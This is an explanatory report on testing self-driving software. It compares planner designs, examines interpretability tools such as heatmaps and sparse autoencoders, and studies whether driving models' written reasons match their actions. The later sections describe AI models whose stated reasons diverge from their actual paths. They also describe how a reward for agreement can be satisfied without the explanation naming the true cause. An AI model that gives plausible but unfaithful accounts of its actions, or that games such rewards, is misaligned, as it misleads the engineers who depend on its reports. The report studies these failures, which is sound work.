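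In a typical test, the car must either wait at a junction or go before another vehicle arrives. Going is safe only if

t ≤ d/v

where t is the time the car needs to reach the point where the routes meet, d is the other vehicle's distance from that point and v is the speed limit, at which it is travelling. The car must also be able to stop behind any vehicle blocking the road beyond. The researchers measured how hard each program could accelerate and brake, and used only situations in which it had a safe option. The table shows how often each chose an unsafe one.

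| Program | Design | Merging | Crossing at a yield sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 0.8% | 55.4% |
| Autoware | Modular | 18.0% | 61.2% |
| Carla | Modular | 9.0% | 47.5% |
| LGSVL | Modular | 31.5% | 58.1% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | 6.8% | 65.5% |
| MILE | End-to-end | 9.5% | 60.3% |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | 11.0% | 71.5% |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | 7.4% | Nearly all |

The tests concentrate on the hardest moments, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary driving. The end-to-end programs did somewhat worse at yield signs, but they beat two of the four modular programs at merging.

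The end-to-end and modular programs differed more clearly in consistency. A car that can pull out safely in front of a vehicle 20 metres away should also manage when the vehicle is 40 metres away. But all four end-to-end programs sometimes passed a harder test and failed an easier one, in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases for the manoeuvres where this happened. Apollo was the only modular program that did this. So passing the hardest tests doesn't show that a system can handle easier ones. InterFuser failed few of the difficult traffic-light tests, but it drove through an ordinary red light when the researchers tested it on one.

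Applying these results to Tesla or Waymo would be a mistake. All eight systems are open programs. Two of the modular systems come built into simulators, and the end-to-end systems are research models much less capable than a commercial system in 2026. The eight also differ from one another in more than architecture.

The same difficulty affects *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which tested one system of each kind in simulation and in the real world. The modular system coped better with changes in how the surroundings looked, but it used lidar, which is largely unaffected by such changes, so its advantage may have come from the sensor rather than the architecture.

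Records from public roads don't show which of the two architectures is safer either. Elluswamy says that driving with Tesla's software is twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually, based on over 10 billion miles, but a human was supervising for nearly all of those miles. Waymo's cars have a much lower injury rate than human drivers, but they operate without a driver and use detailed maps and more types of sensor than Tesla's. These figures can't show how either fleet would have done with the other's architecture.

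The companies make opposite predictions about which design is easier to repair, and there seems to be no published comparison. Agarwal expects engineers to work faster when they can improve one component at a time. Elluswamy expects the reverse in the long run, because patching one part of a modular system tends to break something else, while a large enough network can learn from all the failures at once. Mobileye has argued that every update to one giant network needs careful balancing, which would make it more fragile than a modular system. A developer could test these claims by recording, for both designs, how many days each failure took to fix and how many regression tests the fix broke.

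## What can be seen inside an end-to-end driving model?

Researchers examine an end-to-end model's activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, to find out what its steering depends on. Heatmaps are the older and simpler tool for this. A newer one is the sparse autoencoder, which two research groups applied to driving networks in 2026.

### What a heatmap leaves out

A heatmap colours the parts of a camera image that seem to have affected the network's output most. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests in which many heatmaps stayed the same after researchers randomised the network's weights. A map that doesn't depend on the weights can't show what the network learned. In driving systems, Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, has sometimes highlighted road edges that the network never used. Other researchers tested heatmaps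 by removing the highlighted pixels and retraining the network. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), several methods ranked pixels about as badly as chance, although the way the pixels are replaced can distort such tests.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) tests heatmaps by planting a fault. It adds a small white square to the corner of every training photograph of a car, so the classifier learns to rely on the square. On test photographs with the square, the Grad-CAM heatmap was brightest on the square every time. But the experimenters knew where to look, whereas an engineer who sees a pedestrian lit up on a heatmap has little reason to suspect that the network was responding to the crosswalk stripes under her feet.

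Tidier heatmaps don't necessarily explain the driving either. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn trained their network to use more varied parts of the image, and in one simulated town its heatmaps covered 30% of the area of road users and traffic lights, up from 9%. But the strength of the heatmap correlated only weakly with the two steering outputs (0.122 and 0.186), accounting for less than 4% of the variation in each. On one benchmark the new network ran fewer red lights but more stop signs. Motzkus and Bernhard also point out in *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) that some of what a network learns has no location in the image, such as weather, lighting and the car's own speed.

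### How a sparse autoencoder works

A number inside a network usually has no single meaning, because networks tend to learn more features than they have numbers to store them in. Suppose a layer has three numbers, and the network represents a car ahead with the pattern (1, 1, 0) and a junction with the pattern (0, 1, 1). If the car feature has strength 2 and the junction feature has strength 1, the layer contains (2, 3, 1). The 3 in the middle combines both features, but anyone who knows the two patterns can recover their strengths.

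A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find such patterns without any labels. It approximates the activations x as

x ≈ Dz

Here x is a list of d numbers, D is a table whose m columns are the patterns, and z is a list of m strengths, most of them zero. An encoder E computes z from x. Training adjusts E and D to reduce the squared error ‖x − D E(x)‖² over many scenes, while the driving network stays frozen. Both 2026 studies made z sparse by keeping only the k largest strengths in each scene and setting the rest to zero. Researchers call each pattern a feature.

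The autoencoder's features are identified only by number. To name one, researchers collect the scenes in which it is strongest and look for what those scenes have in common. They can also trace the feature's contribution back to the camera image, which gives a heatmap for that feature alone.

To measure how a feature affects an output f, such as a predicted collision score, researchers replace its strength with its average over the dataset and run the rest of the network again:

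effect of feature i on f = average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ set to its average)|

Calculating every feature's exact effect would take too long, so Motzkus and Bernhard first estimate all the effects from gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each feature's strength. They then calculate the exact effect only for the strongest candidates. To switch a feature off, they set its strength to zero in every scene and pass the rebuilt activations Dz to the next layer in place of x.

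A feature can be very active without supporting the network's decision. In one scene, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was very active, but it counted against the straight path the network chose.

### The car ahead and the traffic light

Motzkus and Bernhard examined two driving networks, GTRS and iPAD, which both score a set of possible paths and choose the best. GTRS also predicts separate scores for qualities such as progress, lane keeping and obeying traffic lights. The researchers inserted the autoencoder just before the scoring stage, after the network has combined camera images, speed and route. They measured driving on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recordings of real traffic and rates each chosen path from 0 to 1. Other road users in NAVSIM don't react to the car, so the benchmark is closer to an open-loop test than to a drive.

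One group of features was active when there was a vehicle directly ahead, and these features affected all of GTRS's scores. Some of these effects make sense, since a vehicle ahead limits progress and can be hit. The features rightly had a much stronger effect on the collision scores for paths likely to hit the vehicle. But one of them, feature 58, also affected the traffic-light score. A vehicle close in front is often queuing at a light, and GTRS seems to have learned to use the vehicle as a clue.

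A network with this shortcut might misjudge a red light when the road ahead is empty, or follow a driver who runs one. The study doesn't show that GTRS does either. Its chosen paths already scored 0.9987 for obeying traffic lights on NAVSIM, so the shortcut could explain hardly any failures there. The formula above also ignores the direction of each change, so a large effect may not be harmful. The researchers measured the effect in the ten scenes where each feature was strongest, which are unlikely to include a red light on an empty road. Engineers could test for this by simulating the same red light with and without a vehicle waiting at it.

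The result for iPAD's rear camera is clearer. Removing the camera's images changed none of the features, and Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient from the network's output to that camera. iPAD had in effect learned to drive without a rear view. This apparently did not hurt its performance on the training data, but it could matter when a car changes lanes in front of a faster vehicle. They suggest either omitting the camera or changing the training so that the network has to use it. Engineers could also have found the problem without an autoencoder, by blanking the camera and checking whether the chosen paths changed.

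### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it by switching off three features. They picked feature 177 because it negatively influenced several scores, and features 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with 177 and also had strong effects.

| NAVSIM score (higher is better) | Autoencoder inserted | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
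| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original network, without an autoencoder, scored 0.524 overall, so the edited version beats it by 0.069. The remaining 0.028 of the gain only makes up for what GTRS lost when the researchers inserted the autoencoder. That autoencoder seems to be one with 256 features, 64 of them active at a time, which reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the activations, but the missing 0.5% evidently mattered for driving. A different autoencoder, with 1,024 features, raised the score to 0.552 with no features switched off. Small distortions of the activations can therefore change the score noticeably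 in either direction, whatever the features represent.

The improvement is still large, and the fall in progress helps explain it. The edited network replaced risky, fast paths with more moderate ones that kept to the lane. This may be a good trade-off, but engineers could perhaps get a similar one without knowing anything about the network's features, by giving progress less weight in the final score. The paper does not compare the edit with that simpler change or with switching off three features at random, so it is unclear how much the analysis contributed.

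It is also unclear whether the gain would hold on new scenes. Motzkus and Bernhard measured it on NAVSIM's evaluation data, and they don't report choosing the features on one set of scenes and testing the edit on another. There are about 2.8 million ways to pick three features out of 256, so choosing and testing on the same scenes can easily produce a set that suits those scenes unusually well. The researchers narrowed the choice by analysing the features' effects instead of trying every set, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain. A proper test would hold out entire drives, because NAVSIM contains many similar moments from the same drive. The researchers did this when they tested how well the features represented the car's speed.

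Motzkus and Bernhard chose features 177, 59 and 71 for their effects on the scores and don't say what the features represent. The edit therefore worked without anyone knowing what the network had wrongly learned, and an engineer would struggle to predict where the edited network might do worse. If feature 177 mostly represents gaps in oncoming traffic, for example, the car might wait too long at junctions, and NAVSIM's average would show only lower progress.

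### Route instructions, edited images and braking

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether features correspond to things in the scene. They built a small driving network that takes one front-camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds and an instruction to go straight, left or right. It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and scores them. On a public Waymo dataset of unusual situations, the path it chose was on average 1.40 metres from the human driver's, slightly better than three comparable networks. Their autoencoder had 384 features, with 24 active at a time.

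Features that tended to be active together formed four main groups. The researchers matched each group to the most common instruction in its scenes. The most active group in a scene then identified that scene's instruction 98.3% of the time. Two groups corresponded to driving straight, one at low speed and the other at high speed. The autoencoder had no labels, so this shows it can organise activations in a way people recognise.

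But the instruction was one of the network's inputs, and so was the car's recent motion. The test recovered information that the researchers already knew was there, which is a sensible check of the tool but reveals little about why the network chose a path. The overall accuracy of 98.3% is also high partly because most of the scenes were straight. Accuracy was 99.8% for straight, 92.9% for left and 86.4% for right, which average to 98.3% only if between about 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always guessing "straight" would have been right that often.

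To measure how much the features depended on the camera, the researchers ran 9,000 images through the network, each with all three instructions and with two motion histories, one stopped and one moving steadily. The instruction and motion history accounted for 67% of the variation in the features on their own. The image accounted for 14.3% by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs, so the features do contain visual information. These percentages depend on how much the researchers varied each input, so they don't prove that the network relies too little on the camera.

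Next, Gagvani and colleagues used image-editing software to change one thing in a scene while keeping the instruction and motion the same. When they turned a green light red, a few features changed sharply and the chosen path changed from driving on to stopping completely. This is much better evidence than a collection of similar scenes, because red lights usually come with other things, such as stopped traffic. But it depends on how well the image is edited, and one edit put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars.

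A feature that responds to a red light doesn't necessarily make the car brake. To check, the researchers amplified features one at a time, measured the change in braking, and compared it with how each feature had responded when an edit added a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian. The two had the same sign in 61% of cases, while chance would give about 50% if positive and negative signs were equally common. The correlation was 0.172, which when squared means that a feature's response to the edit explains only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. The connection may well be real, but an engineer could not count on a feature to control the brakes just because it responded to red lights.

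Some features did have dependable effects. Amplifying feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes in which the researchers tried it. Yet this feature belongs to the group associated with driving straight at high speed, so its name would have been a poor guide to its effect. For curvature, the features' association with bends predicted the direction of their effect only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. Gagvani and colleagues attribute this partly to curvature being numerically sensitive. After naming a feature from the scenes where it is strongest, researchers therefore still need to test its effect.

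Finally, they trained a small add-on network that uses the features to correct the scores of the 50 paths. It reduced the average distance from the human driver's path by 3.44%, or about 5 centimetres. An identical add-on that used the raw activations reduced it by 2.74%, and one with a new encoder trained for the task reduced it by 2.86%. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding a correction at all, and the autoencoder contributed about 1 centimetre beyond the raw activations. The researchers also used the same validation scenes to decide when to stop training the add-on and to measure the improvement, so the gain may be smaller on new scenes. All the tests were open-loop, and nobody has shown that the corrected paths would lead to safer driving, although in one example the add-on chose to stay stopped at a red light when the original network would have accelerated into the junction.

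### Is the fault in the encoder or the classifier?

An engineer may not need to name every feature to repair a network. It could be enough to know whether the network failed to extract the right information from the image or extracted it and then used it badly. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, developed a way to tell these two failures apart in an image classifier. The classifier's encoder turns a photograph into 512 numbers, and its head, a single layer, turns those numbers into a label such as "truck" or "ship".

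The method uses CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with captions, as a reference:

1. A program learns a formula that translates the encoder's 512 numbers into the numbers CLIP would produce for the same image.
2. It takes a photograph that the classifier gets wrong and CLIP gets right.
3. It gives CLIP the translated numbers in place of the photograph and checks which label CLIP now chooses.
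4. If CLIP chooses the wrong label, the program blames the encoder. If CLIP still chooses the right one, the information was present, and the program blames the head.

CLIP labeled one misclassified ship "frog" from the translated numbers, which suggests that the encoder caused the error. It labeled another "ship" where the classifier had labeled it "dog", which suggests that the head caused the error. The classifier made 163 errors on 5,000 test images. CLIP labeled 145 of those images correctly, and the program attributed 61 of these errors to the encoder and 84 to the head.

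Hu and colleagues checked the method by deliberately damaging the classifier. When they randomised some weights in the encoder, the program attributed 91% of the errors it could analyse to the encoder. When they damaged the head, it attributed 98% to the head. Because the researchers knew where the fault was, this is a stronger check than either autoencoder study carried out on its explanations. But the method couldn't reliably locate a fault confined to one group of layers. When they damaged one group within the encoder, the program wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the head.

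For driving, the method would also need a better reference model than CLIP, whose accuracy fell to 14.8% when the researchers changed the images' brightness. That is a serious weakness in a tool meant to explain failures at dusk. Engineers can't use the method on images that CLIP gets wrong, which may include some of the hardest ones. Hu and colleagues tested one classifier on ten kinds of object, including frogs and deer. They also tried to detect misclassifications as they happened and report catching only 16.3% overall. But they list a rate of at least 50% for each of the ten classes, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or calculated differently.

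In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues looked for a similar division in models small enough to run in a car. They generated pairs of simulated street scenes that differed in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. They then trained a probe, a very simple classifier, on each layer's activations to distinguish the two versions. If the probe succeeds but the model answers a question about the pedestrian wrongly, the information reached that layer and the model failed to use it. If the probe fails, the information may have been lost, or it may be present in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

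Both kinds of failure occurred. The models clearly represented the presence of an object but not which way it was facing, and even its presence became harder to detect with distance. If the information is there but the later layers fail to use it, engineers might adjust those layers. If the encoder has lost the information, they probably need different training or a sharper image. However, these models were answering questions, and a driving network might use the same activations differently when choosing a path.

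### Does looking inside find new failures?

The best measured evidence that internal information helps testers comes from heatmaps, despite their faults as explanations. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) tested a driver assistance network on simulated roads. Its program uses a heatmap to find the part of the road the network responded to most, changes the road's shape there and reruns the test, repeating this until the car leaves the road. It found up to 27% more failures than a program that changed roads at random, up to twice as fast. This can work even if the heatmap doesn't faithfully explain the network's behaviour, as long as it directs the search to useful places. But the additional failures were of the same kind that the random program found, a car leaving the road, and the random program might have found as many with more time.

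Changing the scene can expose strange behaviour without using an autoencoder to read the model's activations. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) edited objects out of 210 street scenes one at a time and measured how far this moved the path chosen by Alpamayo 1, a driving model from Nvidia. Removing a red light shifted the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 for a green one. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket, which an engineer could investigate in the same way as GTRS's traffic-light shortcut.

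The racket may be a false alarm. The model's choices are partly random, and only about 40% of the objects ranked among a scene's three most influential stayed in the top three across three runs. Panda and colleagues averaged the runs, but three is a small sample. They also gave the model a single still image from the front camera and blanked the other cameras, so it had much less information than usual.

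None of these studies documents a dangerous driving failure that an autoencoder revealed and ordinary testing had missed. The closest case is GTRS's suspected traffic-light shortcut, which testers had no reason to look for because GTRS scored almost perfectly on traffic lights in NAVSIM. The shortcut still has to be tested in traffic that responds to the car.

Researchers could settle the question more directly by planting faults, as the textbook did with its white square. One team could train several driving networks with hidden shortcuts, such as braking for pedestrians only near crosswalks. A second team could search for the shortcuts with an autoencoder, and a third with edited scenes and simulation. Both would have the same computing budget, and neither would know what to look for. If the second team found shortcuts that the third missed, and the networks then failed in driving tests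 as predicted, developers would have a good reason to add autoencoders to their usual tests.

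## Do a car's explanations match what made it act?

Some driving systems output an explanation along with each decision. Suppose a car slows before a crosswalk and its screen shows "slowing for pedestrian". The explanation is faithful if the pedestrian made the car slow. If the network was responding to the crosswalk stripes instead, the explanation sounds right but is unfaithful, even though there was a pedestrian and the car did slow. An engineer who believed it would wrongly expect the car to slow for a pedestrian where there are no stripes.

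Engineers can test an explanation by changing the stated reason and checking whether the action changes. Suppose a car brakes and its explanation is "pedestrian ahead". Erasing the pedestrian from the camera images tests whether she affected the decision. Keeping the images the same and changing the explanation inside the model to "road clear" tests whether the model used the explanation to choose its path. A model could brake because of the pedestrian and separately generate a correct explanation, in which case its next explanation might be false, since nothing ties the explanations to the braking.

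If removing the pedestrian from the scene doesn't change the car's action, the explanation may still be partly right. When the traffic light is also red, the car will stop with or without the pedestrian, so engineers would have to remove the red light too before concluding that the car ignores her.

### Routing decisions through named concepts

One way to tie an explanation to a decision is to build a planner that can act only on what the explanation contains. Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional did this with the concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, first described it, and *Nature* published the final version in September 2026. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how it works:

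1. The original planner turns sensor data into a summary of the car's surroundings, in numbers that people can't read.
2. CW-Net, which sits in the middle of the planner, converts the summary into named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner has to use these concepts when it chooses a path.
4. The system outputs the concepts as an explanation at the same time as the path.

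A sparse autoencoder finds features that people then have to name, whereas CW-Net starts with named concepts, which it learned to recognise from 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes.

The researchers also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions. Tomov, who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that its driving performance differed by less than 1% in benchmarks against leading driving algorithms. This is good evidence that a readable planner need not drive much worse on average. But the guarantee covers only the version with CW-Net inside. A company that removed CW-Net before release would lose the guarantee, because the original planner may reach the same decision for other reasons.

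### The traffic cone and the cyclist

The researchers put CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and drove it on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with a safety operator in the driver's seat.

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The operator assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Tomov attributes this to the planner's training data and writes that the explanation helped the researchers resolve the problem.

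Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause of the stop, and engineers could have done that without CW-Net. The next hypothesis came from the display, which is valuable because many things besides a cone might stop a car. Engineers could test the new hypothesis directly by forcing the "approaching stopped vehicle" concept to zero at the same spot and seeing whether the planner drives on.

In another test, the car consistently stopped for a cyclist, and the operator assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net's concepts indicated that it wasn't. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency braking system stopped the car when it got too close. After seeing the display, the operator became more careful around the cyclist. Later analysis confirmed that the emergency system had been doing the braking.

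If engineers had only counted collisions, these stops would have looked like successes. But they could also have found the fault without named concepts, since a log of the planned path would have shown it running into the cyclist. The case also shows that CW-Net can't fully explain every stop. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but this is true only of braking that comes from the planner. A complete explanation of this stop would have to include the backup system.

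The track tests suggest that explanations helped safety drivers predict what the car would do. The researchers also tested people without safety-driving experience, including 120 participants in the online study in the 2024 version of the paper. MIT News reports that explanations significantly improved participants' predictions in online studies based on real driving in Las Vegas, but it doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement. Better predictions also don't establish that the explanations would prevent crashes.

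### What a list of concepts can miss

CW-Net can explain a stop only in terms of a list of concepts that the researchers chose in advance. If the planner had learned to stop at a certain kind of kerb, and no concept on the list covered kerbs, training might match that reason to the closest concept available. "Approaching stopped vehicle" could then mean something like "a place where cars in the training data usually stopped". This could be another explanation for the cone test, and it would require a different repair than if the planner really did mistake something for a vehicle.

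Concept scores can also carry information beyond what their names describe. Suppose "approaching stopped vehicle" scores 0.30 on an open road and 0.32 on one with a speed bump. A person would read both scores as "probably no stopped vehicle", but the last part of the planner could learn to slow down at 0.32. The explanation would be faithful, because the score caused the braking, but misleading, because the car would be slowing for the speed bump.

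If a planner drives well on concepts that are often wrong, engineers should suspect that the concept scores carry information beyond what their names describe. The concepts' accuracy was weak in the 2024 version of the paper, but it may have improved, since MIT News credits the large training set with making it good. The 2024 version also includes a case with parked cars in which the concepts did not feed into the decision, so there is no special reason to think that explanation is faithful.

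Motional used an older, experimental planner that Tomov says had "notable gaps". That made sense for a first test because the planner had faults to find, but explanations may reveal less about a better planner whose remaining failures are rare and strange. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026) lists other limits: the researchers tested few scenarios and one type of planner, and drivers needed time to read the concept probabilities.

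The Rundown says researchers still have to demonstrate that the insight comes early enough for reliable intervention. That is a serious limit for anyone hoping to use the display to avoid a crash. At 30 mph a car covers about 27 metres in two seconds, and a driver who spends those seconds reading a screen isn't looking at the road. In the cyclist test, the benefit came on later approaches, when the operator already knew not to trust the planner. An engineer reading the logs afterwards would have no such time pressure, so debugging seems a more promising use than emergency warnings.

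### Driving models that write their reasons

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and produces a driving path. Its vocabulary is much larger than CW-Net's list of concepts, so it can mention a fallen tree or a police officer's hand signal even if no one chose those concepts beforehand. But its path usually depends on more than the text.

In Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a language model receives images and the car's recent motion, then writes a short statement that links a driving decision to its cause, such as moving right because of construction barriers. A separate decoder then calculates a path for about the next six seconds. The decoder can use both the statement and the language model's internal representation of the images and motion, so it could produce a sensible path while ignoring the statement.

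In other models, the text is even less connected to the path the car takes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes designs that produce the two side by side from the same visual information, partly because generating text is slow. In Alpamayo-R1, generating the text took 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each decision.

The training data is another reason for caution. People and an AI labeller watched recordings of human driving and wrote down why the driver had acted. They could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, so they couldn't explain a stop by something that happened later. But they still couldn't know what the driver had been thinking. The model therefore learned to write the reasons an observer would give, which may differ from what produced its own path.

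Learning to write reasons did improve the driving, lowering the model's path error on difficult scenes by about 12% compared with a version trained only on paths. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this usefulness from faithfulness. Practice at describing road scenes might improve a model's internal representation of them, and thus its driving, even if the reasons it writes have no effect on its path.

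### Rewarding agreement

Nvidia tried to make the model's explanations match its actions more closely through reinforcement learning. In this method, the model produces several answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A program converted the path in each answer into simple movements, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compared them with the stated decision. The reward was 1 if both speed and steering matched and 0 otherwise, including when the program couldn't interpret the text. A second AI model separately graded the quality of the reasons from 0 to 5. The table gives the results for a small version of Alpamayo-R1.

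| Training | Quality of reasons | Agreement with path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good reasons | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good reasons made the explanations sound better but match the driving less, so judging a driving model by reading its explanations can mislead. Adding a reward for agreement between the explanations and the driving raised the match above its original level and also reduced the path error.

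But the model can earn that reward by changing its path to match its explanation, or by producing an explanation that fits the path it would have taken anyway. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the explanation gives the real cause. If the explanation says the car is slowing for a pedestrian when it is actually slowing for a red light, the model still gets the full reward because the movements match.

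Foutter and colleagues similarly argue that agreement is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. In 200 scenes, they compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning and had a person judge the reasons. The paths often improved even when the reasons stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a critic, an AI model that checks whether a driving model's description fits the scene, whether each step of its reasoning follows from the last, and whether its path fits its conclusion. Training with the critic's score as a reward produced a faithfulness score 4% higher than training for agreement and 18% higher than training to reduce path error.

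This score still measures consistency, and Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write a consistent explanation while choosing its path some other way. Their edited scenes are more informative. If a model changes lanes because a fallen tree blocks its lane, it should go straight when the tree is edited out. In rare scenes like this, the model trained with the critic responded to the edits 1.6 times as much as a leading existing model.

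### Changing the words

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the other test in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, keeping the images the same and changing the explanation. They altered the meaning of the text each model had written, put it back and let the model calculate a new path. For example, they might replace a statement about stopping for a pedestrian with one saying the path was clear.

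Any change in wording could disturb a model slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect of meaning = path change after the altered text − path change after the paraphrase

A path change is the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. These are the results for three models on the same set of real driving events:

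| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked | Path goes to the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 m | Under 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's explanations usually match its driving, but its path seems to depend more on whether some text is present than on what the text means. When the explanation contains "left" or "right", the path nearly always goes that way, and on a second dataset this held in 187 of 202 scenes. Yet deleting the text moved the path much further than rewriting the decision did. The result was similar for a fourth model, ORION, where rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

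Alpamayo 1.5 has almost the opposite problem. Rewriting its written decision moved its path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras, so the words have some influence. But deleting the words moved the path no more than paraphrasing them did, which suggests that the model would have chosen much the same path without writing anything. Its path went to the stated side less than half the time.

That last figure may be too low. Manalu and colleagues judged whether the car moved left or right by where its path ended, which works better for full turns than for the small movements within a lane that Alpamayo often describes. On a road that curves right with a radius of 500 metres, a car travelling at 15 metres per second ends up about 9 metres to the right of its original heading after 6.4 seconds. If it also moves a metre to the left within its lane, the path still ends 8 metres to the right,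 so an explanation that correctly says the car moved left counts as a contradiction.

Manalu and colleagues also erased the objects that the models had named as reasons. The new explanations stopped mentioning the missing objects, but the paths didn't always change with the explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would move right around a stopped truck. After the edit, it wrote that it would move left, but its path stayed about the same.

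The evidence from other tests is mixed. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) described a change to a scene, such as a green light turning red, and asked driving models for a new path. Most models either overreacted or kept to roughly the path they had planned for the original scene. The models that answered questions about causes more accurately weren't reliably better at adjusting their paths when a cause changed.

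*VLADriveBench* (2026) found a much stronger effect in a closed-loop test of Alpamayo 1.5. When the researchers added a mention of a car to the model's reasoning on an empty simulated street, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds than without it, because small effects on successive decisions added up. But the simulator's images were unlike the model's training data, and the model's reasoning sometimes mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there, so the reasoning may have influenced the driving more than it would on a real street.

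In open-loop tests, the effects were three to five times weaker on Alpamayo-R1 than on Alpamayo 1.5. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, but the public version of Alpamayo-R1 was not. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens the link between a model's words and its driving.

A stronger link between a model's explanations and its actions makes the explanations more useful for debugging, but it doesn't by itself make the car safer. If a model describes a car that isn't there and brakes because of that description, the explanation is faithful but the braking is still a dangerous mistake.

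### Using a mismatch as a warning

If a car's stated reason and its path disagree, at least one is probably wrong, and a program could check for such disagreements while the car drives. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested this idea on 150 decisions by Alpamayo 1.5. They first judged the reasons without looking at the paths and rejected 50, mostly for describing something that wasn't in the scene. Reasons for staying in a lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

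Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 didn't match the car's path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Nine unsafe paths are too few to estimate rates precisely, and the researchers chose scenes for variety, so the figures don't describe ordinary driving. Still, the gap is large enough to make a mismatch worth investigating.

Automatic detection was harder. Yu and colleagues asked AI models to judge whether each path carried out the stated manoeuvre. Given only the points on the path, the models had F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.62, partly because following a bend can look like changing lanes. Adding information about the lanes raised the scores to between 0.65 and 0.82, but false alarms remained common. People had also removed the unreliable reasons beforehand, which nobody could do in a moving car. The check would miss a driving model that wrongly described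 a lane as clear and then drove into it, because the path would match the stated manoeuvre.

A change in the explanation itself may also be a warning. *Lost in Fog* (2026) degraded Alpamayo-R1's camera images in eight ways and found that the kinds of damage that changed its explanations more often also caused larger path errors, with a correlation of 0.99. The damaged images could cause both effects without the explanations influencing the path. Detecting a change also required a clean version of the same scene for comparison, which a car in real fog doesn't have. The warning can also fail completely. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites evidence that small changes to the images can alter Alpamayo-R1's path enough to cause a collision while its stated reason stays exactly the same.

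## How do developers know that a fix has worked?

After engineers change a driving system to fix a failure, they have to show that the failure has stopped and that nothing else has got worse. Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 are unusually good public evidence about this stage, because the company had to tell NHTSA what went wrong and what it changed, and some of the failures then came back.

### Four kinds of fix

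Engineers can try to fix a fault by adding training data and retraining the network. This suits a fault that takes many forms, such as a detector missing half-hidden people, because nobody has to describe every form in advance. Engineers have to check the result on scenes they kept out of the new training data, since a network can do well on the added examples and still miss people in other scenes.

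Developers can also write a rule, such as "stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing". Anyone can read the rule, and it applies whatever path the network outputs. But it works only if the perception system recognises the lights, and it applies even in situations its author didn't think of, such as a broken-down bus with its lights stuck on. Developers therefore need to check every recorded scene in which the rule would change what the car does, not only the failures that prompted it.

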